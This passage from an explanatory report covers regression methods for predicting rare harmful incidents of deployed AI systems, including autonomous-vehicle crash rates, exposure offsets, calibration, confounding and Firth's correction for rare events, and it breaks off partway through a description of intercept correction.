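# Predicting rare harmful incidents in deployed AI systems with regression models

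## What is being predicted, and from what records?

Regression models relate an outcome to recorded conditions. For a deployed AI system, they estimate how likely the system is to cause harm, given where and how people use it. Logistic regression estimates the probability that a single use ends in harm. Poisson regression and related models estimate how many harmful events to expect over a period of use. These estimates are difficult to make for AI systems because serious failures are few and often badly recorded, and the software keeps changing.

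A typical question for an insurer is how many crashes to expect per million miles when a fleet of driverless taxis enters a new city. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) estimates this rate for Miami, Boston and Denver, using a Poisson model of crashes involving Waymo robotaxis. In the four cities whose data the model used, observed rates ranged from 2.9 to 10.2 crashes per million miles. The central estimate was 0.98 for Denver (95% interval 0.2 to 3.9) and 0.68 for Miami (0.05 to 11.3).

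The Miami range would be of little use to an insurer, and both central estimates are lower than any rate observed so far. A likely reason for the low estimates is the software version. In the fitted model, the version that accounts for most of the record has about six times the crash rate of an average version, so a forecast that assumes an average version would be too low.

### Incidents, exposure and rates

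In this report, an incident is an event in which a deployed AI system causes or contributes to a harm, under a definition that the analyst writes down before counting. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also include near misses, and note that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. Near misses can be informative about harm, but a count that combines near misses and harms does not give the rate of either.

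The number of incidents can differ several-fold depending on how an incident is defined. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined 736 crashes of highly automated vehicles that companies had reported to the US government for 2021 to 2024. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, and the answer was yes or maybe for 159 (22%).

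Criteria that look more objective can also mislead. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a study of automated driving systems (ADS), set a minimum severity that a crash met if it involved an injury, an airbag deployment or a tow. Of 2,450 crashes, 1,052 met it. The number fell to 384 when a tow counted only if the other vehicle was towed. Fleet operators tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the crash did little damage, so the tow criterion partly measured how fleets recover their vehicles.

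Crash statistics usually count every crash a car was involved in, whoever was at fault. Of the 64 police-reportable crashes of Waymo cars without a human driver, Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10. A city that wants to know how often these cars crash needs all 64, while an engineer looking for failures of the driving software would start with the 10. The other 54 may also involve software failures, because a car can contribute to a crash without being the main contributor.

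Exposure is the amount of use during which an incident could have happened. For a car, it is usually measured in miles. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by operating other software. Its exposure could be measured in tasks or in tool calls, which are the individual requests it sends to that software. The incident rate is the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure.

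Incident counts can rank systems in the wrong order if they aren't adjusted for exposure, such as miles driven. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed California disengagements, which are occasions when a test car leaves autonomous mode. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo recorded 224 disengagements and Zoox, a smaller competitor, recorded 58. But Zoox had 0.593 per thousand miles, about seven times Waymo's rate of 0.083.

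Observed rates are estimates. A fleet that has driven a million miles without a crash has an observed rate of zero, but it could still crash. The 64 Waymo crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, roughly one every 780,000 miles. *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction* (Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth, 2023) defines extremely rare events as those that make up no more than 1% of cases. Crashes of this kind are far below that threshold if each mile or trip is a case, but might not be if each case is a car's whole working life. Whether an event counts as rare therefore depends on the unit the analyst chooses.

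A covariate is a recorded condition that may raise or lower the risk, such as location, software version or an agent's level of access. Jang's insurance model included intersection density, the mix of road types, and the shares of driving in rain, in fog and at night.

Analysts also need to know these conditions for uneventful use. About 41% of the police-reportable Waymo crashes happened in the dark. If the cars also drove 41% of their miles in the dark, darkness made no difference to the crash rate, but if they drove only 10% of their miles in the dark, it made a large difference. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage broken down by lighting, so they could not treat the share of crashes as a measure of risk.

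### Three things a model can predict

A model may predict the probability of an incident in one use, the expected number of incidents over a period, or the probability of at least one incident in that period. These numbers are close when there is little use and differ more as use grows. The table applies the rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles to different amounts of driving, assuming that the rate is constant and crashes are independent.

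| Amount of driving | Expected crashes | Probability of at least one crash |
|---|---|---|
| One trip of 5 miles | 0.0000064 | about 1 in 156,000 |
| 100,000 miles | 0.13 | 12% |
| 1 million miles | 1.28 | 72% |
| 10 million miles | 12.8 | over 99.99% |

The quantity to predict depends on the decision. Software that decides whether an agent may proceed with a task needs the probability of an incident on that task. An insurer pays for every crash, so it needs the expected number of crashes. Someone planning for a disaster that must never happen needs the probability that it happens at least once.

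The assumption of independence matters most for the 72% figure. If one software fault could cause several crashes, the expected count over a million miles might still be 1.28, but the chance of at least one crash would be lower, because the crashes would fall on fewer occasions.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration measures whether incidents happen about as often as the model predicts. For example, of the tasks given a risk of 1 in 1,000, about 1 in 1,000 should end in an incident. Discrimination measures whether the model gives higher risk to tasks that end in an incident than to tasks that do not. A model can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse.

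Suppose an agent carries out 100,000 tasks, 10,000 of which involve deleting files. A model gives each deletion task a 1% risk of an incident and each of the others a 0.1% risk. It therefore predicts 100 incidents among the deletion tasks and 90 among the rest. The actual counts turn out to be 10 among the deletion tasks and 9 among the rest.

The predictions ranked the tasks correctly, and deletions really were ten times as risky as other tasks, but every estimate was ten times too high. No measure of discrimination would reveal this error, because such measures depend only on the order of the cases, which would stay the same if every prediction were divided by ten.

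Whether the error matters depends on how people use the estimates. If the operator has staff to check 10,000 tasks and sends them the riskiest ones, the ranking is enough. If the operator blocks every task with a predicted risk above 0.5%, it will block all the deletions, although their observed risk was only 0.1%. Underestimating the risk would be worse, because the operator would then let through tasks whose actual risk is above its limit.

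A model can also be calibrated without discriminating between higher-risk and lower-risk tasks. A model that gave every task the average risk of 0.019% would predict the correct total of 19 incidents, but it would not help anyone decide which tasks to check. Pan and colleagues make the same distinction between calibration and discrimination for the confidence scores of AI systems. They argue that developers need both when a threshold determines whether a system acts, abstains or refers the matter to a person.

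### Likelihood and severity

The measures described so far count a scraped bumper and a broken leg equally. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as a joint measure of likelihood and severity. Pan and colleagues give a simple version, which multiplies the probability of a violation by the mean severity of the violations that occur. If severity is measured in money, the result is the expected loss per use. For example, an incident that happens once in 1,000 tasks and costs $100 on average adds ten cents to the expected cost of each task.

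Severity needs its own model because a condition can change how bad incidents are without much changing how often they happen. Driverless cars, for example, often travel empty. Jang compared 167 driverless crashes and found that someone was injured in 44% of those involving occupied cars and 14% of those involving empty ones. Some of that difference may come from the routes and speeds of paid trips, as Jang points out, but an empty car also has no occupants to injure. A single model of injury crashes would mix the chance of crashing with the chance that someone was on board.

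Severity also varies with speed. Teoh and colleagues judged 14% of crashes to be possibly police-reportable when the automated vehicle was standing still and 43% when it was moving at 11 to 24 mph. The expected-loss calculation therefore has to use the mean severity for the conditions in question. An average drawn mostly from crashes with stationary vehicles would understate the expected loss for a fleet that moves on to faster roads.

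Two systems with the same expected loss can also present very different problems. An agent that causes a $100,000 loss once in a million tasks costs ten cents per task on average, the same as an agent that causes a $100 loss once in a thousand tasks. After 50,000 tasks, the operator of the second agent would expect to have seen about 50 losses. The operator of the first would most likely have seen none, and would have no direct evidence for estimating either the probability or the cost of a loss. Pan and colleagues expect this pattern to be common among agents, with most failures harmless and a few catastrophic. They also warn against pooling disengagements with collisions without an explicit model of severity.

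### What a usable record contains

To estimate any of these quantities, an analyst needs a record with the following contents:

- **An event definition**, fixed in advance, with a severity grade for each event and one entry per event. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents, because companies filed updates and two companies sometimes reported the same crash.
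- **Exposure**, measured over the same period and the same kind of use as the events. Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report miles by month and location, and state whether a person was supervising the vehicle.
- **Covariates for eventful and uneventful use**, coded in the same way by every operator. In the federal files Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, whereas Cruise, a former competitor, entered a remote operator. Jang found that selecting "none" kept 455 Waymo incidents and one from any other company.
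- **The system version** for each event and each unit of exposure. Pan and colleagues extend this to prompts, tools and policies, since a change in any of them may make earlier evidence invalid.

Written accounts are a poor substitute for coded fields. Jang used a language model to extract crash details from the operators' narratives and found that, of the 112 crashes in which an airbag deployed, at least 20 had narratives that did not mention the airbag.

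It also helps to know the reporting probability, the chance that an incident enters the record if it occurs. Abraham and colleagues point out that a rise in reports may reflect more harm per use, more use, or more attention from the people who report. Exposure figures help distinguish the first two explanations but cannot rule out the third.

Automated vehicles come closest to having such records. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes on public roads. California requires companies that test automated vehicles there to report collisions within ten days and autonomous mileage every year. But as of July 2026, companies had no federal duty to report mileage. IIHS, the insurance industry's road-safety institute, noted in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that only Waymo volunteered its driverless miles,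 and concluded that nobody could know how often the other companies' vehicles crashed.

Most language-model services publish no comparable record of incidents and use. Pan and colleagues write that there is still no field repository linking agents' failures to their exposure. Some of the data may exist privately, since companies often treat detailed field records as proprietary.

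## How do logistic and Poisson regression turn covariates into a risk?

Both models multiply each covariate, or recorded condition, by a coefficient and add up the results to get a score. Logistic regression then converts the score into a probability, while Poisson regression converts it into an expected count. The analyst chooses which covariates to include, and a computer finds the coefficients that best fit the record.

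Take an invented example. A company runs an AI agent on 250,000 tasks. For 50,000 of them the agent has external write access, which means that it can change data on systems outside its own workspace. The company counts ten incidents:

| Invented record | Tasks | Incidents | Incidents per 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without write access | 200,000 | 4 | 2 |
| With write access | 50,000 | 6 | 12 |

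The rate with write access is six times the rate without it. Division is enough to find this because there are only two groups. If the company split its ten incidents by access, task length, software version and customer, most groups would have no incidents, and division would not give useful rates. A regression model avoids this problem by assuming that each condition multiplies the risk by the same factor in every group, so all ten incidents help estimate that factor.

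### Logistic regression

Logistic regression treats each task as a yes-or-no outcome, y, which equals 1 if the task ended in an incident and 0 if it did not. If p is the probability of an incident, the model is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ

The x's are the covariates and the β's are the coefficients. The right-hand side is the score. Its first term, β₀, is the intercept, which sets the risk when every covariate is zero. The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds of an incident, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, or one to four. The model uses the logarithm of the odds because a probability has to lie between 0 and 1, while a score can take any value, and so can a log-odds. Solving for the probability gives:

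p = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

If x₁ goes up by one and the other covariates stay the same, the log-odds rise by β₁ and the odds are multiplied by exp(β₁), which is called the odds ratio. The example has one covariate, which equals 1 for tasks with write access and 0 for the rest. The fitted intercept is about −10.82 and the coefficient is about 1.79, so the odds ratio is about 6.

Analysts usually find the coefficients by maximum likelihood, meaning that they choose the values that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues (2021), in *To tune or not to tune*, write the quantity to maximise, the log-likelihood, as:

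ℓ(β) = Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

Each task that ended in an incident adds log p to the sum, and every other task adds log(1 − p). Raising the predicted risk of tasks with write access therefore improves the fit for 6 tasks and worsens it for 49,994. The sum is highest when the predicted probability for these tasks is 6 in 50,000. With several covariates there is no formula for the best coefficients, so software approaches them in steps. Šinkovec and colleagues warn that when events are few, the estimates become unstable and tend to be too far from zero.

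### Poisson regression and the offset

Poisson regression describes counts. It assumes that the number of incidents follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of seeing none, one, two and so on when incidents happen independently at a given average rate. The expected number of incidents, μ, is the exposure, m, times the rate:

μ = m × exp(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ)

The exponential keeps the rate above zero. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

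log μ = log m + β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ

*Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an insurance textbook, derives this equation for policies that cover different lengths of time. The term log m is the offset. Software handles it like any other covariate, except that the analyst fixes its coefficient at one, so doubling the number of tasks doubles the expected number of incidents.

Without the offset, the model would compare 6 incidents with 4 and give a ratio of 1.5 instead of 6. If we estimated the offset's coefficient instead of fixing it at 1, and the estimate was 0.8, doubling the number of tasks would raise the expected number of incidents by only 74%. That might be realistic, for instance if customers who run many tasks are more practised, but the model would no longer describe a constant rate per task.

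Exposure often has to combine several measurements. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, modelled crashes on road segments in California and Virginia. They calculated each segment's exposure by multiplying its traffic volume, its length and the number of years of crash records. The same equation for the crash rate can then be used for a long, busy segment and a short, quiet one.

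In a Poisson model, exp(β₁) is a rate ratio, the factor by which the incident rate changes when x₁ goes up by one. The sixfold difference between software versions in Jang's model of robotaxi crashes is a ratio of rates in this sense. The log-likelihood, leaving out a term that does not depend on the coefficients, is:

ℓ(β) = Σ (y log μ − μ)

Here y is the number of incidents in a group. In the example, with λ₀ for the rate without write access and λ₁ for the rate with it, this becomes:

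4 log(200,000 λ₀) − 200,000 λ₀ + 6 log(50,000 λ₁) − 50,000 λ₁

The sum is highest where its slope is zero. For λ₀, this happens when 4/λ₀ = 200,000, so the best estimate is 4 in 200,000. For λ₁, it is 6 in 50,000. We can also use the log-likelihood to compare explanations. If write access made no difference, both groups would have a rate of 4 per 100,000, and we would expect 8 incidents without access and 2 with it. The actual counts are about 46 times as probable under the two separate rates as under the common rate. This ratio somewhat overstates the evidence for separate rates, because those rates were fitted to the same counts.

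### How much ten incidents can show

The uncertainty depends almost entirely on the number of incidents. In the usual approximation, the standard error of the log rate ratio is √(1/4 + 1/6), or about 0.65, regardless of the number of tasks. This gives a 95% interval for the rate ratio of about 1.7 to 21, and an exact method gives a wider one, about 1.4 to 29. The company can be fairly confident that incidents are more frequent with write access, but it can't tell whether they are twice or twenty times as frequent.

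The rate with write access is uncertain too. An exact 95% interval for it runs from about 4.4 to 26 per 100,000 tasks. Suppose the company wants to know the chance of at least one incident in the next 10,000 tasks with access. At 12 per 100,000, the expected number is 1.2. A Poisson distribution with mean μ gives a probability of exp(−μ) that nothing happens, so:

P(at least one) = 1 − exp(−μ) = 1 − exp(−1.2) ≈ 70%

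The same calculation gives 36% and 93% at the two ends of the interval for the rate. A manager who hears only the 70% would have little idea how weak the evidence is.

### Why the two models agree when incidents are rare

The odds ratio and the ratio of probabilities, which statisticians call the risk ratio, differ by a correction factor. If p₁ is the probability of an incident with write access and p₀ the probability without it:

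odds ratio = (p₁ / p₀) × (1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁)

When both probabilities are tiny, both terms in the correction are close to 1. In the example, the correction is 0.99998 / 0.99988, or about 1.0001, so the odds ratio is 6.0006 and the rate ratio is 6. The models' predictions are also close. For the same score, the Poisson model predicts exp(score) incidents per task, while the logistic model predicts an incident probability of exp(score) / (1 + exp(score)). At 12 incidents per 100,000 tasks, the two differ by about one part in 8,000.

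The ratios separate when the unit of analysis is larger than a task. Suppose that the company's log shows only whether each batch of tasks included at least one incident. The rates per task are the same as before, but the chance that a batch includes an incident grows with its size:

| Size of batch | Chance of an incident without access | Chance of an incident with access | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Rate ratio |
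|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task | 0.002% | 0.012% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6 |
| 1,000 tasks | 2.0% | 11.3% | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6 |
| 10,000 tasks | 18% | 70% | 3.9 | 10.5 | 6 |

When the unit is a batch of 10,000 tasks, a batch with write access is only about four times as likely to include an incident, so reading the odds ratio as "ten times as likely" would be far off. *Improved Risk Ratio Approximation by Complementary Log-Log Models* (Tsubota and Beppu, 2025) notes that researchers commonly treat odds ratios and risk ratios as interchangeable only when the outcome affects less than about 10% of cases. Because that percentage depends on the unit, a report of an odds ratio for an AI system should state whether the unit was a tool call, a task or a month.

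The complementary log-log link lets an analyst estimate the rate ratio from a yes-or-no log of this kind. A link is the function that connects the predicted quantity to the score, such as the log-odds in logistic regression. The derivation starts from the equation for at least one incident, p = 1 − exp(−μ). Rearranging it gives −log(1 − p) = μ. Taking logarithms again, and putting in the Poisson model for log μ, gives:

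log(−log(1 − p)) = log m + β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ

The coefficients are the same as in the Poisson model, and exp(β₁) is still a rate ratio. The offset is the logarithm of the batch size, so batches can differ in size. *Generalised Linear Models for Dependent Binary Outcomes* (2019) derives the same link for influenza, starting from a person's chance of escaping infection over a period of steady risk. Tsubota and Beppu proved that the ratio from this link is always closer to the risk ratio than the odds ratio is. In the last row of the table, for example, the rate ratio is 6, the risk ratio is 3.9 and the odds ratio is 10.5.

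A yes-or-no log doesn't record how many incidents occurred, however, so the link has to rely on the Poisson assumption to estimate the rate. If six incidents happened in one burst, the log would show a single "yes" and the model would underestimate the rate. *Spatio-temporal point process intensity estimation using zero-deflated subsampling* (2024), a study of lightning strikes in France, advises against the method if the data may depart significantly from the Poisson assumption. It is therefore better for a company to keep counts when it can.

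Logs can also fail to show the condition under which an incident happened. If an agent had write access for only part of a session, the log might show that something went wrong but not whether the agent had write access at the time. *Modeling Risks with Masked Causes and Variable Exposure* (Meng, Max and Vaida, 2026) presents a model for this problem, using data on 10,948 children. Parents reported how much time each child spent on sport and whether the child had ever had a mild brain injury, but not whether it happened during sport. The model gives each child one expected count of injuries for time in sport and another for the rest of the day, and applies the complementary log-log link to each. It can separate the two rates because some children play much more sport than others. The estimated rate of injury was 8.78 times as high during sport as during the rest of the day (95% interval 4.47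 to 17.27).

That estimate assumes that children are awake for 16 hours a day. Meng and colleagues showed that the ratio depends on this assumption and that the data can't be used to determine the right number of hours. Their formula would give a ratio of about 6.8 for 12 hours and about 12.7 for 24 hours. An agent's rate ratio would be uncertain in the same way if nobody knew how much time it had spent without write access. An error in exposure changes the rate ratio even if every incident was recorded.

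### Why the fitted total always matches the record

Fitting the model by maximum likelihood makes the predicted risks of all 250,000 tasks add up to exactly ten, the number of incidents. A company that checks this total therefore gets no evidence that its model is well calibrated.

At the best-fitting coefficients, the slope of the log-likelihood is zero for every coefficient. In both logistic and Poisson regression, this condition gives one equation, called a score equation, for each covariate xⱼ:

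Σ xⱼ (observed − predicted) = 0

The intercept counts as a covariate that equals 1 for every task. Its equation reduces to Σ (observed − predicted) = 0, so the predicted total must equal the observed total. The covariate for write access equals 1 only for tasks with access, so its equation makes the predicted total for those tasks equal their observed total of six. The same applies to any yes-or-no covariate in the model.

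Predicted incident totals can match the observed totals even when the model is poor. If the analyst replaced write access with a covariate for whether the task's serial number was even, the new model would still predict ten incidents in total, and the right number for even and for odd tasks. An estimate that matches the data exactly can also be unreliable. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which 5 of 100 people in one group had the event, and 1 of 5 in the other. The fitted probabilities equal the observed rates of 5% and 20%, although the 20% is based on a single event.

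Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models*, rank agreement between the average prediction and the observed rate as the least demanding kind of calibration. The next level requires that predictions are not systematically too extreme or too moderate. A logistic model fitted by maximum likelihood also meets this requirement on the data used to fit it, because its fit is already the best available and rescaling its scores could not improve it.

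Actuaries call agreement between the predicted and observed totals the balance property, and they want it so that total premiums equal the recorded losses. *The Balance Property* (Wüthrich, 2026) explains that maximum likelihood guarantees it only for a distribution's canonical link, which is the log-odds for yes-or-no outcomes and the logarithm for Poisson counts. The complementary log-log link is not canonical, so a model that uses it can miss the total even on the data used for fitting. Analysts often force the totals to agree by shifting the intercept. Wüthrich argues that it is more accurate to impose the agreement during fitting, although the proofs, which ChatGPT generated and Wüthrich checked, have not yet been peer reviewed.

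*Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022), a guide for actuaries, uses a data set of insurance claims for workplace injuries as an example. Its analysts fitted several models to three-quarters of the claims and kept the rest for testing. The mean cost of a claim was about 13,000. On the fitting data, the Poisson model's average error was exactly zero, both overall and for each sex. On the test data, it predicted 125 too much per claim on average. Chance could easily explain an error of that size, so the model may well be sound, but only the test data could have shown that it wasn't. A model with a non-canonical link predicted about 1,335 too little per claim on average, an error of 10%, even on the fitting data.

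Testing the model on new data is slow when incidents are as rare as the agent's. Another 50,000 tasks with write access would produce about six incidents on average, and a count of two or eleven would not be very surprising. Some disagreement between predictions and outcomes is normal in any case, as *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* notes of medical models applied to new patients.

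### What the models assume

The 70% forecast relies on three assumptions. One is that incidents are independent given the covariates, meaning that one incident does not make another more likely. If a single software fault caused all six incidents with write access, the company has in effect seen one failure, and the intervals above are too narrow.

Both models also assume that the equation has the right form. They multiply effects together (logistic regression multiplies odds, which is nearly the same as multiplying rates when incidents are rare). Suppose tasks longer than an hour had three times the incident rate of shorter ones, and short tasks without write access had a rate of 2 per 100,000. The model would then predict 2 × 6 × 3 = 36 per 100,000 for long tasks with access, even if the agent had never done such a task. The real rate could be much higher if long tasks gave the agent more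 chances to misuse its access. An analyst can add a separate coefficient for the combination, called an interaction, but estimating it requires incidents in long tasks with access, and there may be none.

Numerical covariates raise a similar problem, because a single coefficient can describe only a risk that steadily rises or steadily falls. In an example from the actuaries' guide, young drivers have many accidents, middle-aged drivers have fewer, and the risk rises again in old age. A model with one coefficient for age cannot fit this pattern, yet its fitted total would still be correct. Its errors would appear only if someone compared predictions with outcomes by age group.

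The forecast also assumes that the rate from the first 50,000 tasks with write access will hold for the next 10,000, as if the agent, its users and their tasks would stay the same. The guide gives the example of a model of Swiss motor claims from the year 2000, which would fit claims from 2015 to 2020 badly because motorways had become safer, even though it might have been a good model in 2000. Software can change much faster than motorways. An update that fixed the fault behind the six incidents would immediately make the 70% too high, and one that introduced a new fault could make it too low.

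### Why removing write access might not help

A model can predict incidents well without showing how to prevent them. The agent has six times as many incidents per task when it has write access, but the access need not be the reason. The company may have granted access mainly for tasks that were riskier anyway. Suppose that some tasks involved customers' live data and others only test data, and that the same ten incidents were distributed like this:

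| Invented breakdown | Tasks | Incidents | Incidents per 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live data, without write access | 20,000 | 4 | 20 |
| Live data, with write access | 30,000 | 6 | 20 |
| Test data, without write access | 180,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Test data, with write access | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |

The totals are the same as before, but write access now makes no difference. Among tasks with live data, the incident rate is 20 per 100,000 with or without write access. The sixfold ratio arose because 60% of the tasks with write access involved live data, compared with 10% of the others. Live data is a confounder, a condition that affects the risk and is also more common among the tasks with write access. If the company removed write access from every task, it would still expect ten incidents.

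An insurer could still use the original model to set premiums, assuming 12 incidents per 100,000 tasks with write access. That rate would be right on average as long as the company kept granting access to the same kinds of task. If the company instead gave every task write access, the model would predict 30 incidents in 250,000 tasks, but in this breakdown there would still be ten.

If write access caused the whole difference, removing it would halve the company's total risk, not cut it sixfold. The 50,000 tasks with write access would then have a rate of 2 per 100,000 and produce one incident instead of six. The other tasks would still produce four, so the total would fall from ten to five. Meng and colleagues describe this kind of calculation for treatments in general. They take the expected number of events under actual exposure and subtract the number expected if all of the exposure had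 been without the treatment. The real effect could be smaller, for example if an agent without write access asked its users to make the same harmful changes by hand.

Coefficients from real data can be hard to interpret, as in the road-crash model of Li and colleagues. After adjustment for road type and several other features, segments with a ramp had about 3.5 times the crash rate of other segments in California, but only 1.7 times in Virginia. Each change in the number of lanes was associated with a crash rate about 7% higher in Virginia and 9% lower in California. Changing the number of lanes is unlikely to make roads more dangerous in one state and safer in the other. Li and colleagues suggest that the differences may come from local traffic, infrastructure and driving habits. A highway engineer should not use such coefficients to decide what to rebuild.

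To estimate a causal effect from records, an analyst has to adjust for the confounders. Meng and colleagues do this by adding either the confounders themselves to the model as covariates or a propensity score, which is the estimated probability of receiving the treatment given the recorded conditions. Both methods work only if the records include the confounders. If the company never noted which tasks used live data, no one could use its log to tell the two explanations apart.

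The company could instead run an experiment, withdrawing write access from randomly chosen tasks so that the two groups would otherwise differ only by chance. But with 50,000 tasks in each group, a true sixfold effect would produce only about six incidents in one group and one in the other.

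## What goes wrong when few failures, or none, have been observed?

Maximum-likelihood coefficients are unreliable when incidents are few, and a group of tasks with no incidents has no usable coefficient. Statisticians have corrections for both problems, but the best-known one makes the average predicted risk too high, which matters when the aim is calibration.

### Why incidents matter more than tasks

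The precision of the company's rate ratio depends almost entirely on its ten incidents, because most of its 250,000 tasks provide very little information. In logistic regression, a task provides information about the coefficients in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is its probability of an incident. When p is tiny, p(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so the information from a group of tasks is roughly the number of incidents expected in it. For the 50,000 tasks with write access, the total is 50,000 × 0.00012 × 0.99988, or about 6.

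If the company found another 200,000 incident-free tasks without write access in its archive, the estimated rate ratio would rise from 6 to 12, but its standard error on the log scale would still be about 0.65. To halve the standard error, the company would need four times as many incidents in each group, which would take a million tasks at current rates.

King and Zeng use the same formula in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001) to explain why events are more informative than non-events. One of their data sets covers 303,814 pairs of countries, of which 1,042 were at war. They conclude that a researcher could leave out most of the peaceful pairs and lose little precision.

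### Rare-events bias

Maximum likelihood also has a systematic error when events are few. King and Zeng give a rough formula for the error in the intercept, for a model with one covariate whose coefficient is already known:

bias of β₀ ≈ (p̄ − 0.5) / (n p̄ (1 − p̄))

Here n is the number of observations and p̄ is the average probability of an event. When events are rare, the formula reduces to −1 / (2 × expected number of events). The intercept is therefore about 0.05 too low with ten expected incidents and 0.005 with a hundred, however many tasks the company ran.

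The source of the bias is easiest to see in a model with only an intercept. The estimated rate is the number of incidents divided by the number of tasks, which is right on average. The intercept is the logarithm of that rate, and a logarithm falls more when the count drops than it rises when the count increases by the same amount. Suppose a company that should expect 10 incidents is equally likely to count 5 or 15. The average count is 10, but the average of the two logarithms is log 8.7, so the estimated intercept is too low on average. For a Poisson count with mean μ, the average logarithm is about log μ − 1/(2μ), which agrees with King and Zeng's formula.

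In a model with covariates, the other coefficients tend to make up for the low intercept, because the predicted number of events has to match the number observed. King and Zeng simulated data sets of 1,000 observations with about 28 events each and found that, on average, the intercept was too low and the slope too high. In *When Bayes goes bad*, Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) found that as they added covariates to a model fitted to 400 people, the intercept became increasingly biased, the other coefficients moved the opposite way, and the estimated overall prevalence hardly changed.

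When few failures have been observed, logistic regression usually gives estimates that are too low for low-risk cases and too high for high-risk cases. King and Zeng write that it "can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events", which can be true of particular cases but not of the average estimate over the data used for fitting.

This bias is minor in the company's model. With four incidents among the tasks without write access, the estimated intercept is about 0.1 too low on average, compared with a standard error of 0.5. The bias becomes more of a problem as the number of covariates grows, as the simulations below with ten covariates show.

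### Separation

Now suppose the company had counted four incidents in the 200,000 tasks without write access and none in the 50,000 with it. This could easily happen by chance. If write access made no difference, 50,000 tasks would produce about one incident on average, with a 37% chance of none.

Maximum likelihood nevertheless estimates that the risk with write access is zero. The contribution of these tasks to the log-likelihood is −50,000 λ₁, where λ₁ is their incident rate, and this is highest when λ₁ is zero. Since the model calculates the rate as an exponential, it can reach zero only if the coefficient for write access goes to minus infinity. This is an example of separation, in which a covariate or a combination of covariates splits events from non-events. (Strictly, it is quasi-complete separation, because the tasks without write access include both.)

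Software does not always warn the user. It adjusts the coefficient in steps, and once the coefficient is far below zero, further steps barely improve the fit. In this example, moving it from −10 to −20 raises the log-likelihood by less than 0.0001. The program then stops and prints a large negative coefficient with a very large standard error, which a careless reader might take as evidence that write access makes the agent safe. Van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, found that the printed coefficient depends on the program's stopping rule, and that programs often report a successful fit.

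Separation becomes more likely as an analyst adds covariates. Suppose there have been ten incidents, and a condition applies to 10% of tasks but has no effect on risk. The chance that none of the incidents occurred under that condition is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With ten independent conditions of this kind, the chance that at least one has no incidents is about 99%.

### Firth's penalty

The statistician David Firth proposed a correction in 1993 that deals with both rare-events bias and separation. Instead of maximising the log-likelihood ℓ(β), the analyst maximises:

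ℓ*(β) = ℓ(β) + ½ log |I(β)|

I(β) is the information matrix, which adds up the p(1 − p) terms described above, and |I(β)| is its determinant, a single number that summarises the total information. As the predicted risk of a group approaches zero, the information about that group also approaches zero, and the logarithm of the determinant goes to minus infinity. The penalty therefore keeps the coefficient finite.

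For a group with k incidents in m tasks, the penalised log-likelihood is almost exactly:

k log λ − mλ + ½ log λ

apart from terms that don't depend on λ. It is highest at λ = (k + ½) / m, so the penalty has the same effect as adding half an incident to the group. For the 50,000 tasks with write access and no incidents, the estimate becomes 1 per 100,000 instead of zero. Adding half an incident also raises the logarithm of the count by about 1/(2k), which roughly cancels the rare-events bias.

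With several covariates, the penalty is no longer a matter of adding half an incident to each group, but Puhr and colleagues explain how it can still be understood as adding artificial data:

1. Fit the model and calculate each task's leverage, h, which measures how strongly the task influences its own predicted risk. The leverages add up to the number of coefficients, including the intercept.
2. Add two artificial copies of each task, one with an incident and one without, and give each copy a weight of h/2.
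3. Fit the model to the enlarged data by maximum likelihood.
4. Recalculate the leverages and repeat until the coefficients settle.

The result solves a modified version of the score equations:

Σ xⱼ (y − p + h(½ − p)) = 0

Firth's correction works well for coefficients. Van Smeden and colleagues tested it in 465 scenarios, with 10,000 simulated data sets each. In the scenarios with 6 to 10 events per covariate, maximum likelihood overestimated the coefficient under study by 8.4% on average, compared with 0.4% for Firth's method. King and Zeng's correction almost always gave answers within half a percent of Firth's, but of the two, only Firth's works when the data are separated.

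In *Logistic regression for rare events*, Allison suggests that a case could be made for always using penalised likelihood, whatever the sample size, and invites counter-arguments. One is that penalisation can make the predicted probabilities less well calibrated.

### The cost to calibration, and two repairs

Half of the artificial records are incidents, so they pull predictions towards 50%. In the earlier small example from Puhr and colleagues, Firth's method raises the estimated risks from 5% and 20% to 5.44% and 25%, and overstates the average risk by 11.6%.

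The artificial records contain (q + 1)/2 extra events, where q is the number of covariates, and this number is a rough estimate of the error. With ten incidents, Firth's method predicts about 11 if there is one covariate and could predict about 15, or 50% too many, if there are nine. The error is therefore largest when there are few incidents and many covariates, which is also when an analyst has most reason to use the method.

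Puhr and colleagues propose two repairs. The first is Firth-type logistic regression with intercept correction (FLIC), which changes only the intercept:

1. Fit the model with Firth's penalty.
2. Calculate each task's score without the intercept.
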